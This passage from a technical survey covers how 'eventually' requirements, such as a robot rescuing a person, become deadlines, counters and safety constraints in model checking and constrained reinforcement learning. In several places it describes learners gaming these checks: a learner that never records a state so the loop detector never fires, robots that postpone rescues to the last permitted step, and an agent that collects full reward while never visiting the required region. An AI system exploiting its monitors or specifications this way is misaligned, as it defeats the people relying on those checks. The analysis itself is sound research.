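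The argument also applies to an environment that can react in several ways, if the requirement must hold on every possible run. A wait of $M+1$ steps then shows that the wait could last forever on some run, even if it ends on the current one. The argument fails if the requirement need only hold with probability 1, because a wait can then be arbitrarily long and still end.

### The counter-based translation

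Biere and colleagues used the same pigeonhole argument in 2002 to introduce their state-recording translation. They observed that engineers often replace "$e$ eventually occurs" with "$e$ occurs within $k$ steps", taking $k$ from the specification or finding it by manual inspection. The two requirements are equivalent if $k$ is at least $|S|$, the number of states in the model. The bounded version would be enormous if written out as a formula ("$e$ now, or at the next step, or at the one after that, …"), so their counter-based translation adds a step counter and a bit that records whether $e$ has occurred. The safety property requires the bit to be on when the counter reaches $|S|$.

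They included this translation only for illustration and called it "not of practical value". A breadth-first search must follow the translation's counter to $|S|$, even if a violating loop is two steps long. For a faulty version of their own counter model, of size 16, that can jump to the required value in one step, the search found the error after 2 rounds with the state-recording translation and after 17 with the counter-based one. With the counter-based translation, a model with a million states would need a million rounds.

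Most of this overhead comes from choosing $k$ without looking at the system. The smallest $k$ that excludes no valid behavior is the length of the longest wait that eventually ends, which in many systems is much smaller than the number of states. A method that searches for $k$ upward from small values can therefore have much less overhead.

### Counting occurrences instead of steps

Claessen and Sörensson (2012) developed such a method, called k-liveness, in *A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts*. The method had to cover all of linear temporal logic, for which a bound on time is not enough. The general problem is to prove that a signal $q$ eventually becomes true and stays true, where $q$ is false whenever a Büchi automaton for the violations is in a marked state. For example, a system may stay in its first state for any number of steps, then pass once through a state where $q$ is false,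 and end in a state where $q$ is true forever. Every run satisfies the requirement, but no single $k$ guarantees that $q$ is always true after step $k$ in every run. However, $q$ is false at no more than one step in each run, so the number of such steps is bounded.

Such a bound exists whenever a finite system satisfies the requirement. If $q$ could be false more than $|S|$ times on some run, the system would be in the same state at two of those times, and repeating the loop between them would make $q$ false infinitely often.

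The algorithm first tries to prove that $q$ is never false, which is a safety property. If it can't, it adds one bit of memory so that the first time $q$ is false is allowed, then tries again. After each further unsuccessful attempt, it adds another bit to allow one more. If a proof succeeds with some number $k$ of bits, the original requirement holds. If the requirement is false, no proof succeeds, so Claessen and Sörensson run a separate search for counterexamples alongside.

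For a single response requirement, the limit on the count becomes a deadline. The automaton for violations guesses which $c$ will go unanswered. From that step it stays in a marked "waiting" state until $e$ occurs, then moves to an unmarked state that it never leaves. All the marked steps on one run therefore belong to the same wait, and "at most $k$ marked steps" means that no wait exceeds $k$ steps. Without the guess, the count would include the steps of every wait, and it would grow without limit if people kept falling in, even if the robot pulled each of them out promptly.

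Under a fairness assumption, the k-liveness count no longer measures elapsed time. Suppose the designer assumes that the bridge is free infinitely often. The marked states are then those in which a person is waiting and the bridge is free, so k-liveness bounds the number of missed opportunities for a rescue. A robot that waits behind a blocked bridge for a hundred steps does not increase the count. A designer could also use this count as a cost signal in learning and limit missed opportunities instead of elapsed time, but this requires a sensor or model that can detect when an opportunity exists.

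Claessen and Sörensson tested the method on 52 problems from the hardware model checking competition, all of which at least one of the compared tools could solve. The basic versions of k-liveness and the state-recording translation each solved 41. They then added a preprocessing step that finds signals that must eventually stop changing and assumes they already have. With this step, k-liveness solved all 52 and the state-recording translation solved 46. The older algorithm FAIR, which has a similar step built in, solved 45.

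With full preprocessing, 42 of the 52 problems needed a bound $k$ of 9 or less, and the largest $k$ needed was 188. Without preprocessing, the method failed on circuits with long counters. On one of them it had reached $k = 625$ when time ran out, whereas $k = 0$ was enough after preprocessing. Raising $k$ one step at a time was much faster than starting at the right value, perhaps because the failed attempts yield facts that help with the final proof.

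In these proofs, $k$ is only a means of establishing the original requirement, and its value doesn't affect how the system under test behaves. The choice of $k$ matters much more in reinforcement learning because the learner adapts its behaviour to it.

### Deadlines in reinforcement learning

Several temporal logics put an explicit time limit on every "eventually". *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) uses time window temporal logic, in which a designer can write "reach A within 20 minutes, then pick up food from B within the next 60". Each formula has a maximum duration $T$, and a program can translate it into a finite automaton. If every training episode lasts $T$ steps, each one either satisfies or violates the formula by the time it ends, which is not guaranteed for a requirement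 without a time limit.

The task in this line of work is to maximise reward while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability $p$ in every episode, including the first. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) adds the automaton state and the remaining time to each state of the MDP. For each combination, it computes a lower bound on the probability of finishing in time and forbids actions that could bring this bound below $p$. *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the designer knows upper and lower limits on each transition probability. Both methods must learn over a large state space that includes time.

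The 2024 method avoids this by keeping two policies apart. One policy heads for the automaton's accepting states by the shortest route, counting only transitions that the designer knows to be sufficiently likely. The other learns to collect reward on the original MDP and ignores the formula. Before each episode the agent selects the first policy with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{p_{\text{low}}}\right),$$

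where $p_{\text{low}}$ is a lower confidence bound on that policy's success rate, estimated from earlier episodes. If the true success rate is at least $p_{\text{low}}$, the episode satisfies the formula with probability at least $p_{\text{low}} \cdot p / p_{\text{low}} = p$. If $p_{\text{low}}$ is still below $p$, the agent always uses the first policy. The guarantee requires that this policy can reach $p$ from every initial state, and it holds only with high confidence, since the estimate may be too optimistic.

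In the experiments, a robot on an 8 × 8 grid had to reach a pickup point within 20 steps, one of two delivery points within the next 20, and its base within 20 more. An episode lasted 62 steps, including short stops, and each move had a 10% chance of going astray. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method of Aksaray and colleagues satisfied the formula more often than required but collected less reward than the switching method, which stayed close to the required rate. When the designer overestimated how often moves go astray, the method of Aksaray and colleagues became even more conservative, while the switching method hardly changed.

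The way the switching method meets the required probability would be unacceptable for some tasks. If $p$ is 0.8 and the first policy almost always succeeds, the robot makes no deliberate attempt at the task in about one in five episodes. This may be fine for deliveries, but a person who falls into the water during such an episode gets no help unless the robot happens to go there while pursuing reward.

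Lin and colleagues also soften the individual deadlines. A robot may reach the pickup point late as long as the whole mission still finishes within $T$. This helps if only the total duration matters and the designer had to guess how to divide it up.

One experiment in *RECREG* sets a deadline for a true response requirement. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine collects divers, and the rule is that it must surface within 30 steps of picking one up. The automaton has 31 states, one fewer than the counter above would use, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it reaches a violation. Over five training runs, the shielded agent scored higher than both constrained methods it was compared with and kept violations rare. The shield must look far enough ahead to recognise that a violation has become likely. As a rule of thumb, *RECREG* suggests looking ahead by the greatest distance from the automaton's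 initial state to its error state, so a longer deadline requires longer predictions.

### Acting after a number of failures

A designer can also have the system intervene when the counter runs out, instead of charging a cost. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, proposes override rules that block a choice after a neural network has made it $n$ times in a row. One application is Custard, a controller that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over a network. It might settle on a low rate and never detect that more bandwidth is available. After ten rounds of identical inputs and outputs, Katz's rule blocks the previous output once. An alternative without a fixed deadline is to block the output at every round with a very low probability, so that a block eventually happens with probability 1.

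Either rule guarantees only that the controller does something different. If Custard responds to the block by lowering its rate, it still hasn't tested for spare bandwidth. Such rules work best when the required event is a single action that they can force. If a robot is fifty steps from the river, blocking its next delivery does not enable it to carry out a rescue. Rules can also conflict. Katz describes one rule that requires an action for certain inputs and another that forbids the same action after three repetitions. Together they can leave the controller with no permitted action, which a model checker can detect before deployment.

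In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) turn rules of this kind into costs. Their wheeled robot had to reach a target without a map, and it sometimes turned a long way left when a short right turn would have been enough. Each turn covers 30°, so they set a limit of $k = 7$ consecutive turns in one direction, which is in effect a deadline for the robot to do something else. With this rule and two others as constraints, the success rate rose from about 87% to 95%, and the unwanted behaviours almost disappeared.

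A verification tool then checked 60 networks trained with the rules and 60 trained without them. For the limit on turns, it proved that 41 of the constrained networks always comply and ran out of time on the other 19 without finding a violation. Of the unconstrained networks, 51 violated the limit and none provably complied. A rule against turning back and forth was harder to learn, and 22 of the 60 constrained networks could still break it. The results are encouraging for short deadlines, but the network did not receive the counter as an input. A robot with a deadline of several hundred steps would need that input to track how much time is left.

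### Choosing the deadline

If $k$ is too small, no policy can meet the deadline. In the corridor with $k = 3$, even a robot that walks straight to the person enters $\bot$ one step before the rescue. Since $\bot$ is permanent, the cost then gives the robot no reason to arrive at step 4 rather than never. The same happens with a reasonable deadline whenever the robot cannot arrive in time. If late rescues still matter, the designer should let the original state keep evolving after a missed deadline and add a further cost for every late step.

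A feasible but tight deadline can make the robot rush. It may push past someone on the bridge because waiting for them to cross would take too long. A designer with a model can compute a minimum for $k$ by finding the shortest safe route to the event from every situation in which a request can arise, and taking the length of the longest of these routes.

A large $k$ makes learning slower. With 1,000 states and $k = 1{,}000$, a table of values needs about a million entries for each action. A neural network avoids this by taking the counter as a single number, but the cost still arrives long after the decision that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost of 1 counts for 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and 0.00004 if it is 1,000 steps away. If episodes last 500 steps, the agent never experiences a violation of a 1,000-step deadline.

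A generous deadline also encourages the robot to delay rescues. If deliveries earn reward and rescues don't, a robot that can read the counter earns the most reward by delivering until it has just enough time left to reach the person. People in the water then wait about $k$ steps, however close the robot was when they fell in.

For this reason the engineer who trains the robot should not choose $k$ by tuning for performance. Every policy that meets a deadline of $k$ steps also meets one of $k+1$, so the highest achievable reward can only stay the same or rise as $k$ grows. Tuning for reward would therefore favour longer deadlines, until slower learning outweighs the benefit. When the requirement names no time limit, the engineer can work out which deadlines are feasible and how many fewer deliveries the robot would make under each. Whoever is responsible for the duty should decide how long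 a person may be left in the water, ideally after consulting the people who might fall in, and record the decision and the reasons for it in the specification.

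## What changes when the environment is random

The loop-detecting reduction declares a violation when a state recurs during a wait, because a deterministic system that returns to a state will repeat what it did there. In a random environment, the robot can take the same action in the same state and get a different result, so a repeated state doesn't prove that the awaited event will never occur.

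Suppose the robot stands on the bank and throws a rope to the person in the water. With probability 0.2, the person catches it and the robot pulls them out. With probability 0.8, the person misses, the robot winds the rope back in, and the system returns to the same state as before the throw. The first $n$ throws all fail with probability $0.8^n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. A robot that keeps throwing therefore rescues the person with probability 1, after five throws on average. But a loop detector that recorded the state before the first throw reports an error if that throw fails, which happens with probability 0.8.

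### Sure and almost-sure satisfaction

The trace on which every throw fails is possible in the model, but its probability is 0. A robot that keeps throwing therefore satisfies the response requirement almost surely (with probability 1) but not surely (on every possible trace). If the policy and environment are both deterministic, each starting state has only one trace, so the two notions coincide.

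The loop detector is correct for sure satisfaction, because a repeated state shows that the wait lasts forever on some possible run. But by this standard the robot can't fulfil its duty, just as if an enemy controlled the river and made every throw miss. Almost-sure satisfaction is usually more sensible for a robot whose actions sometimes fail by chance.

Verification researchers often require a liveness property to hold with probability 1 for every way of making the choices that a model leaves open. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) calls a program almost-surely terminating if it stops with probability 1 however those choices are made, and *Liveness of Randomised Parameterised Systems under Arbitrary Schedulers* (2016) lists "almost-sure liveness" among the names for the same problem in MDPs. In reinforcement learning, the open choices are the learner's own actions,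 so the learner only needs to find one policy that satisfies the property with probability 1.

In a finite MDP, an endless wait must repeat a state, so a detector that flags every repeated state misses no real violation and passes the first of the three tests for a reduction. It fails the second because it also flags runs that would have ended in a rescue.

The number of false alarms can be very large. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) studies monitors for Markov chains, systems where only chance decides the next state. An MDP becomes a Markov chain once its policy is fixed. The paper's "cautious" monitor restarts a run as soon as the run has closed a loop that lacks the required event. It restarts violating runs with probability 1. In one example, however, the run has to pass through $n$ states and may stay in each of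 them for more than one step. Staying put closes a loop, so the monitor restarts the run. A run therefore gets through with probability only $1/2^n$, about one in a thousand for ten states.

### Who chooses what to record

A model checker tries every possible moment for recording a state, but in an MDP either the policy or the environment has to choose one during the run. If the learner chooses, through an extra action, its best choice is never to record a state. Without a recorded state there can be no match, so the learner incurs no cost even though the person stays in the water.

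Giving such choices to the learner is nevertheless common practice. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton may have several possible transitions for the same input, and *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in an MDP the controller has to make these choices too, based only on the past. The learner benefits from choosing well there because the automata accept traces that satisfy the requirement, whereas the loop detector looks for traces that violate it, so the learner benefits from choices that leave violations undetected.

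*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) points out that even a learner that tries to choose well can fail, because the best choice may depend on future events. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the automaton accepts every trace, but a learner that has to make its choices during the run succeeds with probability 0. The paper calls an automaton good for MDPs if having to choose during the run never reduces the best achievable probability of success. Deterministic automata always qualify. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) shows that a player with a winning strategy in a game can lose that strategy when an opponent controls the choices.

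The definition of the loop detector suggests three remedies.

At each step of the wait, the environment could, with probability 0.1, replace the record with the current state. If the policy is memoryless and can't see the record, this detects every endless wait with probability 1, because the run keeps returning to the same states and eventually one of them stays on record until the run returns to it. A robot that sees the record can still avoid detection by moving to another part of the corridor whenever the environment records its current cell. Hiding the record prevents this, but the cost then no longer fits a CMDP.

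The monitor could store the set of all states visited during the wait. The robot can't avoid returning to a stored state forever, because it runs out of new ones. But 20 states without the event have $2^{20}$ subsets, over a million, and the learner would have to treat each combination of state and subset separately. This monitor also raises the most false alarms, since any repeated state sets it off.

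A deadline uses a counter that involves no guess and needs only $k+2$ values, and the robot can't prevent the counter from rising. It still raises false alarms, but the designer can make them rarer by increasing $k$.

The deadline is the easiest of the three remedies to use in a random environment. None of them identifies exactly the runs on which the event never occurs.

### Where a run ends up

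To calculate how often that happens, we can fix a policy that depends only on the state of the product MDP, which includes the waiting flag and any other finite memory the policy uses. This gives a finite Markov chain. A bottom component of the chain is a set of states that no transition leaves and in which every state can be reached from every other. With probability 1, a run enters a bottom component and then visits each of its states infinitely often.

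In the product, there are two possibilities for each bottom component. If some state in it has the flag off, the run returns to that state again and again, so every request is answered. If the flag is on in all its states, the event never occurs there and some request stays open forever. Let $\mathcal{W}_\pi$ be the set of bottom components of the second kind under policy $\pi$. A run can enter at most one of them, so

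$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{violation}) = \sum_{B \in \mathcal{W}_\pi} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the run enters } B).$$

If the robot keeps throwing the rope, the state "waiting on the bank" is not a bottom component, because a successful throw takes the robot out of it, so the sum is 0. If the robot stands still on the bank, that state is a bottom component and the sum is 1.

When the policy is not fixed, end components take the place of bottom components. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, define an end component as a non-empty set of states $R$ together with a non-empty set of actions $B$ such that

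- every action in $B$ that is available in a state of $R$ leads only to states in $R$, whatever the random outcome,
- the system can get from any state in $R$ to any other using only actions in $B$.

A policy can keep a run in an end component forever. The state "waiting on the bank" with the action "stand still" is an end component, but with the action "throw the rope" it is not, because a throw may succeed. Brázdil and colleagues also give the standard result that under any policy, a run eventually stays inside some end component with probability 1. So every policy satisfies the response requirement almost surely if and only if the system can't reach any end component in which the flag is always on. This condition rarely holds when the robot is free to ignore the person.

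The formula for the violation probability gives an exact error set, namely the states in the components of $\mathcal{W}_\pi$. A run that enters this set violates the requirement, and a run that never enters it satisfies the requirement with probability 1. But the set depends on the policy. For example, cells 2 and 3 of the corridor with the flag on form a bottom component if the robot shuttles between them, but not if it walks to cell 5. A cost in a CMDP can't depend on what the policy will do later. A designer could recompute the set after every change of policy, but this requires a model of the transitions, and the learner's cost would keep changing.

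Making every end component without the event into an error state would remove the dependence on the policy, but it would be too strict, because the robot would be in error from the moment the person fell in. Cells 1 to 4 with the flag on, together with all moves among them, form one such end component.

### Unreachable events and postponed ones

Sometimes the awaited event can no longer happen whatever the robot does, for example if the robot drops its only rope into the river and has no other way to help. Let $D$ be the set of states where the flag is on and no policy has a positive probability of reaching the event. This set depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A designer who knows the possible transitions can therefore merge $D$ into the error state $\bot$ without causing any false alarms.

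This detects the robot that has lost its rope but not the one that delivers packages forever, because a rescue is still possible from every state on its route. The same is true of anything a robot does inside an end component, because it can get from any state of the component to any other with probability 1, as *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) notes for the largest such components. All states of an end component therefore have the same maximal probability of reaching the event, a fact that *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses to simplify models. If the robot could rescue the person with probability 1 at the start, it still can after a million steps of deliveries. No step reduces the maximal probability of a rescue, so the robot would never incur a cost for reducing it.

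Algorithms that compute the maximal probability of reaching a target often remove the option of waiting. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "staying" actions, which belong to an end component, from "exit" actions, and collapses each maximal end component into a single state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) assumes that there are no end components outside the terminal states, so an agent cannot postpone termination forever. This makes sense if reaching the target is the only aim, but the delivery robot earns its reward through staying actions. A model that collapses the corridor into one state can't represent how many packages the robot delivers before it goes to the river.

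### Repetition as statistical evidence

Although one repetition proves nothing in a random environment, many repetitions are evidence that a run is stuck. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, use this to decide when to stop simulating a Markov chain. They assume a known lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition. Suppose a run has been moving around in a set of states that is not a bottom component. At least one of these states has a transition out of the set, with probability at least $p_{\min}$. If the run has left each state $k$ times without leaving the set, it has missed that exit $k$ times in a row, which happens with probability at most

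$$(1 - p_{\min})^k.$$

For $p_{\min} = 0.01$, about 500 visits to each state bring this below 1%. For the robot with the rope, if we know that every transition has probability at least 0.2, 21 failed throws are enough, since $0.8^{21} \approx 0.009$.

Esparza and colleagues build a "bold" monitor on the same idea. It requires more repetitions each time the run moves to a new set of states, because each new set could cause another false alarm. A designer who knows $p_{\min}$ can limit the proportion of satisfying runs that the monitor restarts to at most any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$. In a Bluetooth model where a fifth of all runs satisfy the property, the best possible monitor would need five restarts on average. The bold monitor with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ averaged 6.6 restarts over five trials, and the cautious one needed slightly more.

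Unlike a deadline, counting repeated visits to states does not penalize the robot for a long walk through new states. Counting works for testing a finished policy, but during training the policy changes between visits, so the visits no longer come from the same Markov chain. The monitor also has to store how often the run has visited each state, which is far more information than a learner can add to its state.

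### Choosing a deadline from success probabilities

If the robot throws the rope once per step, a deadline of $k$ steps allows $k$ throws and fails with probability

$$\Pr(\text{no rescue within } k \text{ steps}) = 0.8^k.$$

With $k = 20$ this is 0.0115, and with $k = 21$ it is 0.0092. So 21 throws bring the risk of a false alarm below 1%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the designer accepts a risk of $\delta$, the number of attempts must be at least

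$$k \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If the robot needs at most $d$ steps to reach the bank, the deadline should be $d + k$.

The false-alarm rate depends strongly on $p$. If throws succeed with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, a deadline of 21 throws raises a false alarm about 65% of the time, and the deadline would have to be 228 throws to bring that rate below 1%. A designer who is unsure about $p$ should therefore use a cautiously low estimate.

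A deadline equal to the number of states without the event is always long enough in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the necessary deadline can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose the robot has to climb a muddy bank in ten stages, and at each stage it slips back to the bottom with probability one half. It needs ten successes in a row, which takes $2^{11} - 2 = 2{,}046$ steps on average, although the climb has only eleven states including the top. Esparza and colleagues prove a similar exponential lower bound for their problem, even when the monitor is given the whole Markov chain.

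### A deadline that expires at random

No counter is needed if the deadline expires at random. Before each step that begins with the waiting flag on, the system enters $\bot$ with probability $1 - \gamma$ and otherwise continues as usual. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) introduced deadlines of this kind in geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), where "eventually" means within a random number of steps drawn from a geometric distribution.

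Let $T$ be the number of steps from the request to the event, with $T = \infty$ if the event never occurs. The wait survives $T$ independent trials with probability $\gamma^T$, so for a single request

$$\Pr(\text{the run enters } \bot) = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T],$$

where $\gamma^\infty = 0$. For the robot with the rope, $T = t$ has probability $0.2 \cdot 0.8^{t-1}$, and summing the geometric series gives

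$$1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = 1 - \frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1 - 0.8\,\gamma} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1 - 0.8\,\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 0.048. (In the construction of Littman and colleagues the step on which the event occurs carries no risk, which would lower the figure to about 0.038.)

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\gamma^T$ approaches 1 if $T$ is finite and stays at 0 if $T$ is infinite. For any fixed policy, the probability of entering $\bot$ therefore approaches $\Pr(T = \infty)$, the probability that the event never occurs. If the event occurs with probability 1, the probability of a false alarm is at most $1-\gamma$ times the average wait, because $1 - \gamma^T \le (1-\gamma)\,T$. For an average wait of five steps, $\gamma = 0.998$ keeps this probability below 1%.

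A random deadline needs no memory beyond the waiting flag, so the product MDP has at most $2|S| + 1$ states. For the corridor, this bound is 11, compared with 26 for a fixed deadline of four steps. In one task from the GLTL paper, an agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell. The task's 25-cell grid becomes an MDP with 98 states.

The random deadline also removes the incentive to wait until the last moment. However long the robot has delayed, the expected time left is the same, so any further delay risks missing the deadline. Littman and colleagues observe that the resulting policies tend to satisfy a formula quickly.

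However, a random deadline sometimes expires very early. To keep the risk of running out of time below 1%, the robot with the rope needs a random deadline of about 500 steps on average, but a fixed one of 21. With that random deadline, a robot that never attempts a rescue would go undetected for about 500 steps on average.

For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, the preference for speed can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the robot can take a safe route that always ends in a rescue after 100 steps, or try a jump that rescues the person at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise wrecks the robot. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe route avoids $\bot$ with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ and the jump with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.99 \approx 0.50$, so the learner would choose the jump, and half the time the person would never be rescued. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it would take the safe route, but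 it would make the same mistake if the safe route were long enough. An ordinary learner maximises the same quantity, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, if it receives a discounted reward of 1 for reaching a target. Chang and Bansal cite a proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves the best policies in general.

### Repeated requests

All these risks apply to each request separately, and $\bot$ is permanent. If people keep falling in, even a robot that throws the rope every time will eventually miss a deadline. With $k = 21$, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60% over 100 rescues and 1 over infinitely many requests.

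Letting $\gamma$ approach 1 doesn't solve this problem for random deadlines. Let $W$ be the total number of steps a run spends waiting across all requests. The run avoids $\bot$ with probability $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^W]$. If people keep falling in, $W$ is infinite even when every wait is short, so the run enters $\bot$ with probability 1 for every $\gamma < 1$. In GLTL the outer "always" expires too, so the formula covers only a random stretch of the run. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) defines these expirations as independent random events for each operator.

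Another option is to extend the deadline with every request. If the first person gets 21 throws, the second 22, the third 23 and so on, the probability that a robot that always throws ever misses a deadline is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} 0.8^{21+i} = \frac{0.8^{21}}{0.2} \approx 0.046.$$

Every deadline is still finite, so a robot that abandons someone forever always enters $\bot$. *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves a related result for a tester that restarts runs that seem to be failing. If the time allowed before a restart has a fixed upper bound, then on some system the tester restarts every run, even though every run would have satisfied the property if allowed to continue. If the time allowed grows without bound and satisfying runs have positive probability, the tester restarts only finitely many times with probability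 1.

Growing deadlines need an unbounded counter, which makes the product MDP infinite. They also let the robot leave later people in the water for longer. For a robot that runs indefinitely, it is usually more practical to let the run continue after a missed deadline and limit the proportion of requests handled late, or to use a reward construction designed for repeated events.

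## Existence of optimal policies and guarantees from samples

A designer could skip the reduction and look directly for the policy that earns the most discounted reward among all policies that satisfy $G(c \to F e)$ with probability 1. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, study this problem for ω-regular requirements, those that a Büchi automaton can express. They show that an optimal policy may not exist. Under a safety requirement, an optimal policy does exist as long as at least one policy satisfies the requirement.

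### A rescue that is always worth postponing

Suppose a person is in the water from the start. The robot earns 1 for every step it spends on deliveries, the discount factor is 0.9, and a rescue ends the reward. A robot that delivers for $k$ steps and then rescues the person earns

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} 0.9^t = 10\,(1 - 0.9^k),$$

which is 6.51 for $k = 10$ and 8.78 for $k = 20$. One more step of deliveries always adds $0.9^k$, so no $k$ is best. The total approaches 10, but the robot earns 10 only if it delivers forever and never rescues anyone. The example of Zeitler and colleagues has the same structure, with three states and a reward on every second step.

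If the rescue takes only one step without reward and the deliveries then resume, the robot earns $10 - 0.9^k$, which also keeps rising with $k$. Whenever the rescue reduces the robot's reward, postponing it increases the total, because discounting makes a later loss smaller. A learner that keeps improving its reward within the constraint will therefore keep making the person wait longer.

A deadline of $k$ steps removes the problem. The best policy delivers for $k$ steps, rescues the person at the last moment and earns $10(1 - 0.9^k)$. This is $10 \cdot 0.9^k$ less than the unattainable 10, a difference of 3.49 for ten steps, 1.22 for twenty and less than 0.1 from 44 steps on.

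### Why a safety constraint has an optimum

Zeitler and colleagues credit the safety result to earlier work by Miller and colleagues. If some policy stays within a set of safe states with probability 1, then there is an optimal policy among those that do, and it can be deterministic and memoryless. In the product MDP, "never enter $\bot$" is a constraint of this kind, so the result also applies to deadlines.

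Liveness and safety properties behave differently in the limit. As $k$ grows, the policy "deliver for $k$ steps, then rescue" agrees with "deliver forever" for longer and longer, and its reward approaches that of delivering forever. Each of these policies fulfils the duty to rescue, but the policy they approach does not. This can't happen with a safety property. If the limit policy violated the property with positive probability, it would produce some bad prefix with positive probability. Because that prefix is finite, policies far enough along the sequence would also produce it with positive probability, and so violate the property too. Alpern and Schneider's description of safety properties as closed sets expresses the same fact about traces.

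The result assumes that some policy meets the deadline with probability 1. The robot with the rope has no such policy, however long the deadline is, so the designer has to allow a small probability of entering $\bot$.

### Nearly optimal policies

Even where no optimum exists, a policy can satisfy the requirement with probability 1 and earn within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum, the limit that the rewards approach. Zeitler and colleagues prove that such a policy exists for every $\varepsilon > 0$ if any policy satisfies the requirement, and that an algorithm that knows the MDP can find one in polynomial time. Their construction has three steps.

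1. Remove every state from which no policy can satisfy the requirement with probability 1, and every action that might lead to such a state.
2. In what remains, compute one policy that maximises the reward and another that satisfies the requirement with probability 1.
3. Follow the first policy for $k$ steps and the second from then on.

The first step ensures that the requirement can still be met at the switch. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, switching loses at most the reward available afterwards, $\gamma^k r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In the example this is $10 \cdot 0.9^k$, so $\varepsilon = 1$ requires 22 steps of deliveries, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires 44 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ requires 66.

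So the tolerance acts as a deadline, although nobody chose it for that purpose. An engineer who lowers $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.01 to get a more accurate solution triples the time the person spends in the water.

The construction needs a step counter, but Zeitler and colleagues prove that memoryless policies also suffice if they can randomise. In the example, a robot that attends to the person with probability $q$ at each step and otherwise delivers earns $(1-q)/(0.1 + 0.9q)$ on average. To earn 9, it must set $q = 1/91$, which makes the person wait 90 steps on average. A robot with a counter can earn the same reward with a wait of only 22 steps. A deterministic memoryless policy either attends to the person at once, earning 0, or never does.

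### Replacing the hard constraint by a penalty

Zeitler and colleagues also reduce the problem to ordinary discounted reward, so that a standard learning algorithm can solve it. They treat requirements of the form "visit a set $G$ of states infinitely often", and every ω-regular requirement takes this form in the product with a suitable Büchi automaton. For the response requirement, $G$ contains the states with the waiting flag off.

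The altered MDP counts steps. During the first $k$ steps the policy may depend on the count, but afterwards it must act the same way whenever it is in the same state. Starting some steps after step $k$, each visit to $G$ moves the run to a "success" copy of the MDP with probability $\xi$. A run that has not reached this copy by step $m$ receives a penalty. A policy that satisfies the requirement keeps returning to $G$, so it almost certainly reaches the copy in time if $m$ is large. A policy that violates the requirement has some probability of getting stuck outside $G$ and receiving the penalty. If $m$ and the penalty are large enough, the best policy under this restriction satisfies the requirement and has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum.

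This is a deadline reduction, with the deadline at step $m$. It gives information about the infinite future only because the policy can't change after step $k$. Without that restriction, the robot could answer every request until step $m$ and ignore all later ones.

Zeitler and colleagues tested the approach on simulated aircraft that follow a leader. At each step the learner chooses between a safe controller and an experimental one, earning a reward of 1 for the experimental one. It must also reach a target region without colliding. In the hardest task, two aircraft must visit the same region repeatedly, but never at the same time. The table gives the reward as a percentage of the maximum, followed by the percentage of episodes that met all constraints. PPO and SAC are standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, and CPO is an algorithm for CMDPs.

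| Method | One follower | One follower, obstacles | Two followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, safety penalty only | 78.4 / 2 | 94.3 / 20 | 99.2 / 0 |
| PPO, full penalty | 53.1 / 100 | 89.2 / 100 | 59.4 / 100 |
| SAC, full penalty | 48.7 / 100 | 92.8 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| CPO | 40.5 / 100 | 24.3 / 0 | 22.6 / 12 |

With two followers, SAC learned to collect the full reward but never sent either aircraft to the region, like the robot that delivers forever. CPO sent both in together, which sometimes succeeded and otherwise broke the separation rule. CPO trained on about a quarter as many interactions as the others. Its cost limit was 1, so if a run can incur the cost of 1 only once, every policy satisfies the limit.

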